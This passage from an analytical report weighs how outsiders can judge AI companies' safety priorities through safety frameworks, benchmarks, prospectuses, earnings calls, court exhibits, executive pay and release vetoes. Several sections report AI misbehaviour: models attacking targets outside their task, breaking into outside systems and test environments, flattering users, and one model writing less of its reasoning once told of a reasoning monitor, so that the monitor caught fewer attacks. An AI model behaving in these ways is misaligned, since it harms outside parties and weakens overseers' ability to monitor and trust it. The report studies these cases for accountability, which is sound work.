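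The second condition requires progress at double the normal rate, or as much in one year as Anthropic would expect in two. If better algorithms and more computing normally make training nine times as effective in a year, double the rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

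A share of research can't be converted directly into a rate of progress. As a rough guide, suppose researchers' time is the only limit and the work Claude leads takes none of it. If Claude leads a share s, progress speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

| Share of research Claude leads | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |

In practice people have to supervise Claude, and experiments have to wait for chips, so the speed-up at 26% is probably smaller. But it could be larger if Claude runs useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried.

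METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this doesn't necessarily meet the condition in Anthropic's policy. METR looked at well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns ability in general, and last year's rate may not be the right baseline. If Anthropic did decide that it had crossed the threshold, the policy would require an outside review of any Risk Report on a model past the threshold that Anthropic published with important parts removed, but would not require Anthropic to pause.

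OpenAI has set dates for automating research. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

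Three days before that announcement, OpenAI had reported that Astra was below even the High threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra had found and fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's research, too few to reach the threshold. The two announcements are compatible, since an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer, but it is hard to tell from them how close OpenAI is to the threshold.

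OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is harder to reconcile with its safety framework. The framework's Critical threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research, and the signs of it are a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. An automated researcher might be useful without being superhuman, but the goal is still close to a capability that would require OpenAI to stop until it has specified the right safeguards. The requirement to specify those safeguards has no date.

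### Whether safety tests measure safety

A model can score better on a safety test because it is safer or just because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of models a general-ability score based on ordinary benchmarks and checked how closely it followed their scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability, and scores on a popular test of truthfulness mostly tracked it. A company could train a bigger model, see its "safety" score rise, and report progress without having done any safety work. The researchers called this safetywashing and argued that good safety tests should measure something that doesn't improve automatically with ability.

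That was in 2024, before companies routinely tested agents that work for hours. The decoy test in the first table avoids part of the problem. OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks, including some that may be impossible, and left a tempting shortcut through the surrounding system. Greater ability reduces a model's need to cheat only on tasks it can solve, so ability alone can't easily explain Astra's zero attempts, compared with 56% for Sol. But OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face attack and trained Astra to respect such limits. It later added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't show the model is reliable elsewhere.

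The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different result. The Next Web reported that in simulations with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, an early version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. This measure counts only completed attacks, so it combines how often a model tries to attack with how often it succeeds. Sol may have tried as often as Astra but failed more. The combined rate matters most for judging real damage, but a safety team needs to separate the two to decide whether to work on the model's behaviour or on the barriers around it.

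Safety measurements can also become less reliable when a model can tell that it is being monitored. OpenAI asked Astra to attack a decoy, and a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught every attack. When testers mentioned the monitor, without telling Astra to hide anything, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A second monitor, which also saw Astra's actions, still caught all of them. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48% for Sol. In this respect, greater ability made the safety measurement less trustworthy, a problem that *Safetywashing* did not test for.

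### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes grades for AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators. Eight independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance.

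| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is much more capable than people. The grades predate Anthropic's new policy, the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's Critical rating, so they are a poor guide to how the companies stand now.

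Google DeepMind objected that an earlier edition of the index didn't take all of its safety work into account. That is a fair criticism of any grade based largely on disclosure, because a careful but secretive company will look careless. The grades also depend on the experts' judgement, and the institute chooses both the experts and the indicators. But an outsider has little else to go on, and a company that thinks its grade is unfair can usually improve it by publishing more about what it already does. An overall grade is least useful for judging priorities, because a company can earn credit for a well-written safety policy that has never required it to give anything up.

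## Inferring priorities from filings, earnings calls and leaked memos

Outsiders who want to know what a company gave up for safety mostly have to rely on documents that executives wrote for other audiences, such as shareholders or their own staff. The weight a document deserves depends on who the author expected to read it, what the consequences of a false statement would have been, and how it became public.

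### Audiences and penalties

| Document | Intended readers | Penalty for a false statement | What outsiders miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Buyers of the shares, and the regulator | Lawsuits; prosecution if the lie was deliberate | Whatever the lawyers thought unimportant or unwise to mention |
| Earnings call | Analysts and shareholders | Lawsuits, though forecasts have some protection | Subjects that neither executives nor analysts raise |
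| Investor deck | A few private investors | Fraud claims, if an investor finds out | Every deck that nobody leaks |
| Leaked memo | Employees | Staff stop believing the boss | Other memos, and the parts the journalist didn't quote |
| Court exhibit | Usually colleagues, years earlier | None at the time; perjury for lying about it in court | Whatever neither side's lawyers used, or the judge sealed |
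| Public post | Everyone | Usually embarrassment | Whatever the author would rather not discuss |

According to the cover of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, it is a criminal offense to tell people that a regulator has approved the shares or checked the document. The Securities Act of 1933 is a broader deterrent because it lets buyers sue a company over a materially false prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

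The threat of a lawsuit best deters false statements about facts that someone can check. American courts usually dismiss claims over vague statements, such as a commitment to integrity, which they call puffery. Anthropic could get into serious trouble for misstating its revenue, but probably not for exaggerating its concern for humanity.

Social media posts normally carry less risk for the person making them than any other kind of statement, except when they concern a listed company's finances. In 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take his car company Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the securities regulator.

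A memo doesn't carry the legal weight of a filing, but it may contain an instruction to staff. Altman's "code red" memo is better evidence of priorities than a memo about values, because employees would soon have noticed if nobody had been moved to new work. Executives also know that a message to thousands of people may reach a newspaper, so they may write it partly for outside readers.

A company's silence is hard to interpret during a share sale, because the law limits how it may promote the shares. In June, Anthropic announced its confidential filing in a few sentences, under a rule that allows little beyond the basic facts. It later declined to answer a newspaper's questions about the prospectus, citing the "quiet period". But Amodei published his September essay on slowing AI development during these months, so the rules explain silence about the business better than they explain silence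 about safety.

### Why risk factors are weak evidence of concern

The "risk factors" in a prospectus list things that could hurt the investment. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic's list includes the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but because of this requirement, including it is not necessarily an admission.

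If a company discloses a risk and the harm then happens, shareholders will find it harder to claim that the company misled them. Omitting a risk could be very expensive in a share sale this large, and including it takes only another paragraph, so lawyers have good reason to list a danger even if the chief executive never thinks about it.

The law also affects the wording. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for describing security flaws as a possibility when it had already found one in its social network, Google+. Anthropic begins its first risk factor by saying that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended ways. It had disclosed that summer that its models broke into other organisations' systems, so a careful lawyer would have insisted on the words about the past.

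Risk factors are also about harm to shareholders. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For investors, this means the company might have to pay for the damage itself. Financial Express lists more ordinary risks, such as failed training runs and the concentration of advanced chip factories in Taiwan.

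Lists of risk factors are still informative. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that American companies facing more risk disclosed more risk factors, and gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. So a long passage about misbehaving models is reasonable evidence that models misbehave, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders would give up money to prevent it.

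### Pledges, costs and probabilities

A better way to infer priorities is to start by recording what an executive said and to whom. The next step is to check whether the company gave anything up, since a company can make a promise just as easily without meaning it. It also helps to compare statements made to the same audience at different times, because any change is then less likely to come from adapting the message to the listeners. The last step is to look for cases that contradict the conclusion.

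Bayes' rule shows why costs matter so much. Call a company "committed" if it would give up a lot of revenue for safety. Let p be the chance that it is committed before one sees the evidence, a the chance that a committed company would produce that evidence, and b the chance that an uncommitted one would. The new chance is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

All the probabilities in this table are invented, and p starts at 50%.

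| What the company does | If committed (a) | If uncommitted (b) | New chance that it is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety pledge | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Publishes no pledge | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Cancels a costly launch over safety | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Cancels no such launch | 70% | 95% | 42% |

A public pledge is very weak evidence that a company is committed, because almost every company makes one. For the same reason, refusing to publish one is fairly strong evidence that a company isn't committed. Cancelling a launch is persuasive evidence of commitment because an uncommitted company would rarely do it, even if committed companies don't do it often either.

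That conclusion depends on b. OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety one to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so an uncommitted company might have done the same. If b were 20% instead of 5%, the cancellation would raise the chance to only 60%.

The number of launches that went ahead also matters. Suppose a committed company has a 30% chance of cancelling each launch, an uncommitted company has a 5% chance, and each decision is independent. If a company has made ten launch decisions and cancelled once, the chance of exactly one cancellation is 12% for a committed company and 32% for an uncommitted one. The chance that the company is committed therefore falls from 50% to 28%. Someone who had heard only about the cancellation would have put it at 86%.

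### The counts in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic revised its prospectus many times, and journalists counted different versions. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* found the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the 318-page version of 26 October. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a Barron's article, counted 88 risk factors over 93 pages. It doesn't name the version, but its share price of $74 and commitments of $900.9 billion match the 10 November amendment described in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

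The October version had about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. That is 30% of a 318-page total, or 21% of the nearly 440 pages that Barron's reports. The totals probably differ mainly because only the longer one includes the financial statements at the back.

Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, citing Reuters, reports that an earlier confidential draft gave about 80 of its 261 main pages to risk and 48 to the business. SpaceX used about 38 of 277 pages for its risks. The difference probably doesn't mean that SpaceX, which puts people on rockets, worries half as much as a company that sells software.

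The 42 mentions of "Company Purpose" are even less informative. Anthropic defined the term once, as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and lawyers repeat a defined term wherever a clause depends on it. A company that writes the term once will write it 42 times whether or not it is committed, so with the probabilities above, all 42 mentions raise the chance that Anthropic is committed from 50% to only 53%, the same as one mention would. Counting each mention as a new pledge would wrongly raise it to 99%.

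### Three readings of the same document

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the October version plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

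A Los Angeles Times columnist who read the same version was struck by how hard Anthropic tries to warn people. He doubts the mission for a different reason, arguing that a company can write down good intentions and later abandon them. He notes that Google went public with the motto "Don't be evil" and within a decade paid a then-record $22.5 million penalty in a privacy case. He also quotes Anthropic's admission that it "cannot assure" investors it will achieve its purpose.

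The critics disagree about how strong the warnings are because they compare them with different things. The warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what Amodei says elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The prospectus says only that AI "could" pose such a risk, which would be true even if the chance were one in a million.

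Anthropic's founders ask investors to read their letter as a sincere statement of purpose. They call it their personal responsibility to help the world understand the risks of AI and to reduce those from their own models, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that they also tell shareholders that owning the stock means joining this effort. The founders know their own motives better than either critic does, but they were selling shares at the time, and founders who cared only about the share price could have written the same letter.

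The prospectus is more useful where it is specific. Anthropic admits that its models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This weakens the company's own safety claims, so it had little reason to write it unless it was true. But Hindustan Times notes that the confidential draft called safety work "resource-intensive" without saying how much Anthropic spends. The company had said separately that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. Quarterly figures would be much better evidence, since one week may be unusual. Outsiders also have no comparable figure for other companies.

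Different parts of the document can also reveal a conflict between priorities. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points out that Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic warns that the effects of regular use on mental health "are not yet fully understood". These statements don't show whether Anthropic would put business growth or users' mental health first if a habit-forming feature brought in business customers, but they give readers reason to ask when it launches one.

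### What changed, and what it cost

Comparing versions of a document removes much of the boilerplate, because standard wording stays the same. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) found in *Lazy Prices* that when American companies substantially changed the wording of their regular reports, their shares tended to do worse over the following months. Investors had apparently not read the changes closely.

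In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which its safety policy sets at twice the normal rate, Rijo reports. The warning wasn't in the filing a week earlier. Augment, which compares successive versions of prospectuses, cautions that a change can come from a regulator's comment, a new development or the managers' own choice. Whatever the reason for this one, someone at Anthropic evidently thought the threshold was close enough that investors should know.

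The clearest harm to Anthropic's business described in the prospectus comes from a dispute with the US government. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and it warns investors that customers may delay purchases because of the dispute.

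A company that wasn't committed to its limits would probably have given way, so this is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up sales to keep a limit they have set. But they may not have foreseen how harshly the government would react. If so, they knowingly accepted a smaller loss than they suffered. The dispute is also about what customers do with AI, so it shows little about whether Anthropic would delay a model of its own.

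Thezvi concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next model. He may have read the filing correctly even though his prediction was wrong. Prospective shareholders dislike delays, so Anthropic had a reason to sound less willing to delay a model than it was.

The launches should be considered along with the delays. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and published the price range for its shares the next day. According to Rzeczpospolita, they were its first frontier models since Amodei's September appeal, and the company said they had passed rigorous safety tests. A committed company could also have released them if the tests were good, but the dates fit a company that wanted new products to show investors.

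### What companies tell private investors

In 2023 TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic fundraising deck. *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, Central Point News' repost of the story, reports that the company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch.

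That summer, Anthropic gave journalists another reason for building such models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* explains the company's view that safety research can't rely on theory alone and needs advanced models to work on. Anthropic may have believed both reasons, but the deck still matters because people who read only the public argument wouldn't have learned that the company also hoped for a lead nobody could close. The forecast looks poor so far, since different companies have kept taking the top place on Epoch's index.

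In the operating agreement of its for-profit company, OpenAI used to suggest that investors view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and stated that its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Like a risk factor in a financial filing, this wording protected OpenAI from disappointed investors. Investors still put in tens of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's limit on investors' returns was a more serious commitment. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any excess would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no such cap. The non-profit kept a large stake and control of the board, so the mission remained part of the structure. But OpenAI removed the part that could have cost investors the most, when they already valued the company at around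 $500 billion.

### Counting words on an earnings call

On an earnings call, executives of a listed company read prepared remarks and then take questions from analysts. Counting how often they mention safety, users and spending can mislead, because words can carry a different meaning in business. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) found that almost three-quarters of the words a standard dictionary counted as negative usually aren't negative in company reports. For example, "cost" and "tax" are ordinary business terms, and "vice" is often part of the title "vice-president".

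In an invented example, a chief executive tells analysts:

> Our assistant now has 900 million users. We are raising capital spending by $10 billion. Safety is central to everything we do, and we have a safe balance sheet. We held our new model back for five weeks after a test found that it would help hackers, and lost about $300 million in sales.

A simple count gives one mention of users, one of spending and two of safety. One safety mention is about debt, and the other is the kind of pledge almost every company makes. The only good evidence of a priority is the last sentence of the passage, which contains none of the counted words.

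A count of topics mentioned on Meta's earnings calls would be high for users and spending in any quarter, because the company routinely reports how many people use its apps and forecasts its capital expenditure. Analysts then ask about spending because their clients' money is at stake. A low count for safety would partly reflect what analysts chose to ask. If Zuckerberg avoided a direct question about a delayed model, that would be stronger evidence of Meta's priorities.

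On Meta's April 2026 earnings call, Zuckerberg admitted that he lacked a precise plan for the growth of Meta's AI products. This was the most revealing moment of the call because he was asking shareholders to accept a cost without a forecast of the return. Counting mentions of products or growth would have included the remark but not shown its significance.

Comparing earnings calls can work better than counting mentions within one. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Llama 4 was meant to lead, but a year later he promised them only "good" models. The audience was the same, so the change probably reflects what happened to Llama 4 in between. It doesn't show that he cared less about leading, because an executive who has already disappointed investors has good reason to promise less.

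More sophisticated methods have had modest success. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) analysed nearly 30,000 transcripts and classed a call as deceptive if the company later had to correct its accounts substantially. Its models, based on word patterns, did 6% to 16% better than random guessing. That might help an auditor decide which companies to examine first, but it is far too little to judge one executive by. The study could also rely on later corrections to identify false accounts, but companies don't issue formal corrections for insincere safety pledges.

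### Emails and messages in court

Court exhibits can show what people wrote in private. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its mission. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

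OpenAI published that exchange a few days after Musk sued, because it damaged his case. Musk's lawyers later filed emails that were awkward for OpenAI. In one from September 2017, Sutskever told Musk he feared that the structure they were negotiating would give him "unilateral absolute control" over extremely capable AI. In the same email he asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

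Sutskever worked with Altman and still couldn't tell what he wanted most, so outsiders should be modest about what they infer from a prospectus. His question shows that a close colleague had doubts during a tense negotiation, but it isn't evidence that Altman had some other motive. Each side in the lawsuit also had a reason to choose emails from the tensest moments.

The child-safety litigation against Meta has produced a more direct statement of priorities. School districts, states and families accuse Meta and other social media companies of harming young users. In a brief that became public in November 2025, the plaintiffs cite a 2021 text message in which Zuckerberg wrote that he wouldn't call child safety his top concern "when I have a number of other areas I'm more focused on", and gave the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality project, as an example. In a public post in October 2021, he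 had written that it was "very important to me that everything we build is safe and good for kids."

The two statements can both be true, since something can be very important without coming first. But only the private one ranks child safety against another goal, and outsiders usually can't see such rankings. Meta responded that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes". That is a reasonable worry about exhibits in general, because if one message in 100,000 sounds callous, a company that hands over a million will have about ten, however much it cares. The objection is weaker here, because a chief executive can't have written many messages about how child safety ranks among his concerns.

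Reuters reported that the brief also accuses Zuckerberg of rejecting or ignoring requests for more child-safety funding from Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive. If the full record supports this, it would be stronger evidence than the text message, because he would have been deciding how much to spend. An outsider would still need to know how much Clegg asked for, what Meta was already spending and whether Zuckerberg turned down other departments that year.

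## Tying pay and release decisions to safety results

Outsiders would have to infer less about a lab's priorities if bad safety results predictably reduced executives' pay or delayed launches. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed a financial reward for good results on its main safety measures. Among the large technology companies, Microsoft comes closest to offering such a reward, because it bases part of its executives' bonuses on cybersecurity.

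### Microsoft's security score

Microsoft linked pay to security after two hacks. Chinese hackers got into US officials' email accounts in 2023, and Russian hackers got into Microsoft leaders' accounts around the start of 2024. In April 2024 a US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded that the first breach was preventable and that Microsoft had not given security investment enough priority, according to VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*. Fortune (2024) reported that chief executive Satya Nadella asked Microsoft's board to cut his cash bonus for that fiscal year by more than half. He received $5.2 million instead of more than $10 million.

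The following year, security counted towards executives' bonuses for the first time. GeekWire describes this as part of an effort to appease regulators and lawmakers. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) gives the weights and results for Nadella, from which one can work out the dollar values:

| Part of Nadella's pay, year to June 2025 | Target value | What determines it | Result |
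|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed | |
| Bonus for revenue and operating profit | $5.25 million | Financial targets set in advance | 117% of target |
| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | Directors' judgement | 140% |
| Bonus for products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million | Directors' judgement | 160% |
| Bonus for culture | $0.75 million | Directors' judgement | 155% |
| Shares | $50 million | Revenue growth and shareholder return over three years | Known in 2027 |

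Nadella scored 140% on security, out of a possible 200%, which earned him about $1.05 million. A score of zero would have cost him that amount, about a fifth of the pay cut he had requested a year earlier. Security made up 1.25% of his target pay, or about $750,000. Revenue from Xbox games and services determined 15% of his share award, or about $7.5 million, ten times as much.

A serious breach could also reduce the share award, by driving away customers or lowering the share price. The award can shrink by a quarter or grow by half, depending on how Microsoft's shareholder return compares with that of other large American companies. If revenue growth is on target, the difference between the lowest and highest awards is $37.5 million. So Nadella has a much larger financial reason to avoid a breach that investors would punish than one they would ignore.

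Microsoft says its independent directors considered indicators such as risk reduction, customer trust and a "security mindset culture". They also considered other executives' views of Nadella and his self-assessment. Their reasons for the 140% include a security programme equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. These are mostly things Microsoft did, and they don't show how much harder its systems had become to break into. The explanation includes no count of breaches and no description of what would have earned a score below 100%.

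A yearly score can also miss flaws that come to light later. In July 2025, weeks after the fiscal year ended, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organisations that included US government agencies. The flaws had existed during the year for which Nadella scored 140%. Microsoft's policy on recovering pay covers misconduct and corrected accounts, but would not normally cover an honest failure to find a flaw. The company could instead hold back part of the bonus for several years.

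Nadella's total pay for the year to June 2026 fell by about 6% to $90.6 million. His cash bonus rose from $9.56 million to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, cites a report that weak Xbox revenue pulled the bonus down, but it can only have limited the increase. Neither article gives his security score.

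### Research on pay tied to social goals

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School made the best-known case against such bonuses in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022). (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) They studied pay at S&P 100 companies and made two main objections.

One argument against tying pay to safety results follows the multitask model, in which people neglect unrewarded tasks to focus on rewarded ones. A bonus formula can cover only a few aspects of a few groups' welfare, so it may leave the people it was meant to help worse off overall. For example, an AI company that paid bonuses for reducing successful hacks might move engineers away from studying whether its models deceive users.

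Their second objection is that outsiders can rarely tell whether the bonus is a real incentive or just extra pay presented as one. Microsoft does better than most because it publishes the weight and the score, but shareholders still can't check whether 140% was generous.

Other researchers have found benefits. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) studied large American companies in *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria in executive compensation*. Companies that added these criteria to executive pay later took a longer-term view, reduced their emissions, produced more environmental inventions and rose in market value. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023), Cohen, Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein used data from many countries and also found better environmental and social results after adoption, but not better financial ones.

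A company may tie pay to emissions because it has already decided to cut them, and would have cut them anyway. Researchers can adjust for differences they observe between companies, but a board's intentions are hard to adjust for. The design of the targets may also matter. In *Do Corporate Social Performance Targets in Executive Compensation Contribute to Corporate Social Performance?* (2018), Karen Maas found that having social targets made no difference by itself, but hard, quantitative targets were associated with improvement.

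These results are encouraging for anything a company can count often, such as emissions or unpatched software, but less relevant to rare disasters, because a company may have no bad results to count until a disaster happens.

### Injury rates at Texas City and Transocean

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had been watching the refinery's injury rate, which American employers calculate as

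injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

where 200,000 hours is about a year's work for 100 people. Suppose a refinery records 24 injuries in 4 million hours, a rate of 1.2. If better boots and handrails prevent half of them, the rate falls to 0.6. The rate would be the same whether or not anyone had repaired a broken gauge on a tower full of flammable liquid.

Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reviewed process safety at BP's five American refineries. Its report (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The Texas City refinery had a low injury rate in 2004, although three people died in accidents there that year.

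The refinery's bonus plan had the same weakness. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that cost counted for 50% of the bonus and safety for 10%. The only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate. Giving safety a larger share of the bonus might have led the refinery to install more handrails without making an explosion any less likely.

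The injury rate is a lagging indicator because it counts harm that has already happened. A leading indicator, such as the number of overdue inspections or the share of alarms that fail a test, measures the state of the defences before harm occurs. The Texas City explosion began when operators overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Staff had already reported that the tower's level gauge was faulty, and operators had also filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in most of the earlier restarts that investigators reviewed. The number of restarts in which this happened would have been a good leading indicator. The Baker panel told BP to develop both kinds of indicator.

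Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Nine of them worked for Transocean, which owned the rig and had leased it to BP. The next spring, Transocean told shareholders in its proxy statement that by its own measures 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The measures were the rate of recordable incidents and a rate based on how severe incidents could have been. Safety accounted for a quarter of the executives' bonus formula, so they received safety bonuses for the year of the disaster. After a public outcry, they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

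Transocean withheld all executive bonuses for 2009 because four workers died that year. The board's judgement in 2009 gave a more sensible result than the formula did in 2010, which complicates the case for hard targets. Boards probably need both a formula that outsiders can check and a duty to reduce bonuses after a disaster that the formula misses.

On the day of the explosion, managers from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss work. Even seven years without a disaster would have been weak evidence that the rig was safe. A rig with a 2% yearly chance of disaster has an 87% chance of getting through seven years without one, and a rig ten times safer has a 99% chance.

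AI companies' lagging indicators include the number of times their models break out of a test environment. Leading indicators include the share of a model's activity that monitors cover and the time staff take to answer an alert. The incident count is also flawed because it depends on how hard the company looks. Anthropic discovered Claude's break-ins only by reviewing past test runs. A bonus for a low incident count would have rewarded Anthropic's leaders for skipping that review.

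There is little evidence that safety bonuses discourage workers from reporting injuries. In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies of how these bonuses affect reporting, and neither found an effect. But experts and industry officials told the agency that bonuses for low injury rates may discourage reporting.

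### Pairing growth targets with safety measures

Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, recommended in *High Output Management* (1983) that managers pair each indicator with another that measures its likely side effect. A warehouse manager who has to cut stock should also report how often the warehouse runs out of items. An AI company could pair a launch date with the share of planned tests that staff have finished, or daily users with the share of users who seem unhealthily attached to the chatbot.

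The way a company combines the two numbers matters more than having both. Suppose a product team's bonus is 90% growth and 10% safety. The team beats its growth target by half and scores zero on safety:

weighted average = 0.9 × 150% + 0.1 × 0% = 135%

product of the scores = 150% × 0% = 0%

Averaging the scores gives the team well over its full bonus even when it fails completely on safety. Multiplying them prevents this and makes safety worth more to the team as growth improves. But it also gives the team a much stronger motive to manipulate the safety score, as Wells Fargo's staff did with the funding rate. A safety score that can reduce a bonus to zero should therefore come from someone who doesn't share in that bonus.

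Rare harms are also easy to miss in an ordinary product test. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If a new version raised that to 0.18%, OpenAI would need about 290,000 users in each half of an A/B test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but a team that ran a smaller test because it only needed to measure growth would often miss the increase and conclude that the new version was harmless.

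### Vetoes outside the product line

With a veto, unlike with a bonus, the product team can't make up for a bad safety result with good sales. The person who holds the veto needs to be independent of the people who want to launch. After the Columbia disaster, investigators recommended that NASA create a technical authority with control over all waivers of safety requirements. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

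OpenAI has a similar arrangement, at least formally. When it reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the safety committee of its non-profit board could halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the non-profit's board but not the company's, which gave him some distance from its commercial goals.

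The committee still depends on OpenAI's staff for information. A committee that saw only test scores would probably have approved the GPT-4o update that flattered users too. Letting testers report directly to whoever holds the veto would help.

A veto can also become too hard to use, because the holder gets plenty of blame for the sales that a delay loses and little credit for preventing an accident that no one saw. At Anthropic, a falling share price could add to the pressure. The trust and the founders haven't yet disagreed publicly about a release.

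Someone who can veto a release but has no stake in the product's success may make the opposite mistake and block a useful model because of a remote danger. Letting the chief executive overrule the veto would make this mistake less likely, but might make the veto meaningless. A reasonable compromise is to allow an override only if the chief executive gives reasons in writing and tells the whole board before the launch.

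### Outside evaluators and auditors

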